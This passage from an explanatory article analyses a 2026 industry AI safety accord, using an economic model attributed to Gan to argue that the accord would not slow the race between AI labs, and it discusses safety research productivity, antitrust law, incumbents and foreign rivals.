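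The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord is not legally enforceable and contains no penalties. Webindia123 reported that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later, but said they would carry them out regardless. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page document as industry self-regulation adopted after a series of AI safety failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slower pace earlier that month, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

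The accord changes neither cause of the gap. Companies owe no more for harming others than they did before, and arriving first is worth just as much. Gan finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and labs would still gain as much by going faster. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this, since each lab could still choose its own speed.

The audits could still make AI safer, by leading companies to spend more on safety or by making safety research more productive. But Gan finds that labs respond to safer technology by racing faster. These are the results for more productive safety research:

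| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs stay at 50% research | Research share they choose | Risk at that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement. Racing also offsets part of the gain if every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs move all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the same safety share were set under a common rule. Gan's model probably exaggerates this shift into capability research, because it gives labs no revenue from the computing power that serves their customers.

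The accord might slow some releases indirectly. A company that takes it seriously will sometimes find a problem that takes months to fix, and the accord commits it to doing so. But the accord doesn't require development to stop in the meantime. The accord's outside evaluators could also help verify a later limit on speed, although rivals would learn little from them now because companies don't have to publish the results.

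### Antitrust, incumbents and foreign rivals

A common rule would require competitors to hold back their products together, which antitrust law is normally meant to prevent. That concern is reasonable, because a joint slowdown can be profitable even when there is no catastrophe to avoid, and companies could use safety as an excuse to form a cartel. Even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites.

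American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which courts judge qualifying research ventures and standards work by a *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan argues for treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. In return for waiting, customers would also get a larger share of the labs' computing power, about 95 percent under the common rule compared with 45 percent when labs race in the baseline.

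If a government set the rule, the companies would not have to agree with one another. The government could also check whether outsiders gain from the delay by comparing the added risk with the break-even risk described earlier. This comparison would help distinguish a safety rule from a cartel, because a cartel's delay makes its customers worse off.

Critics of a slowdown have also warned that it would protect today's leading companies. In Gan's model, a slowdown raises each lab's expected payoff from 24 billion dollars to 79 billion, but most of the increase comes from a lower chance of losing everything. A government could tax each lab up to 55 billion dollars in expectation and still leave it no worse off than in the race. If the tax fell mainly on the eventual winner, it would also reduce the prize for winning.

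A rule that gives every lab the same research share keeps the labs in their current order, because those with more computing power still advance faster. A limit on capability would be fairer to newcomers, since smaller labs could catch up before it affected them. But it would also bring more labs to the dangerous frontier, where each may add its own risk.

The most difficult objection is that a domestic rule would not bind foreign labs. Gan's formulas partly answer it for the case where two of the three labs obey the rule and the third is abroad. The foreign lab is in the same position as the lab that broke its promise in the earlier example. It does best at about 4 percent research, because it has a comfortable lead and would suffer from a catastrophe it caused. The probability of catastrophe falls to about 17 percent, and the two labs that obey the rule each expect about 42 billion dollars,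 more than the 24 billion they expect from a three-way race.

This calculation may overstate the benefit of the domestic rule. It starts from a race with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and it assumes that the foreign lab believes in the danger and trusts the other two to stay slow. It also treats the foreign lab's victory as an ordinary commercial loss. A government that feared military defeat would consider that victory much worse, and might abandon the rule as soon as its rival caught up. The race could then resume with a smaller lead to use for safety work, as Shulman warned.

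A rule covering both countries would avoid this, and the letter Fortune described calls for international coordination on the tools for verifying a slowdown. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president refused in the autumn of 2026, in the same week as the accord and despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.
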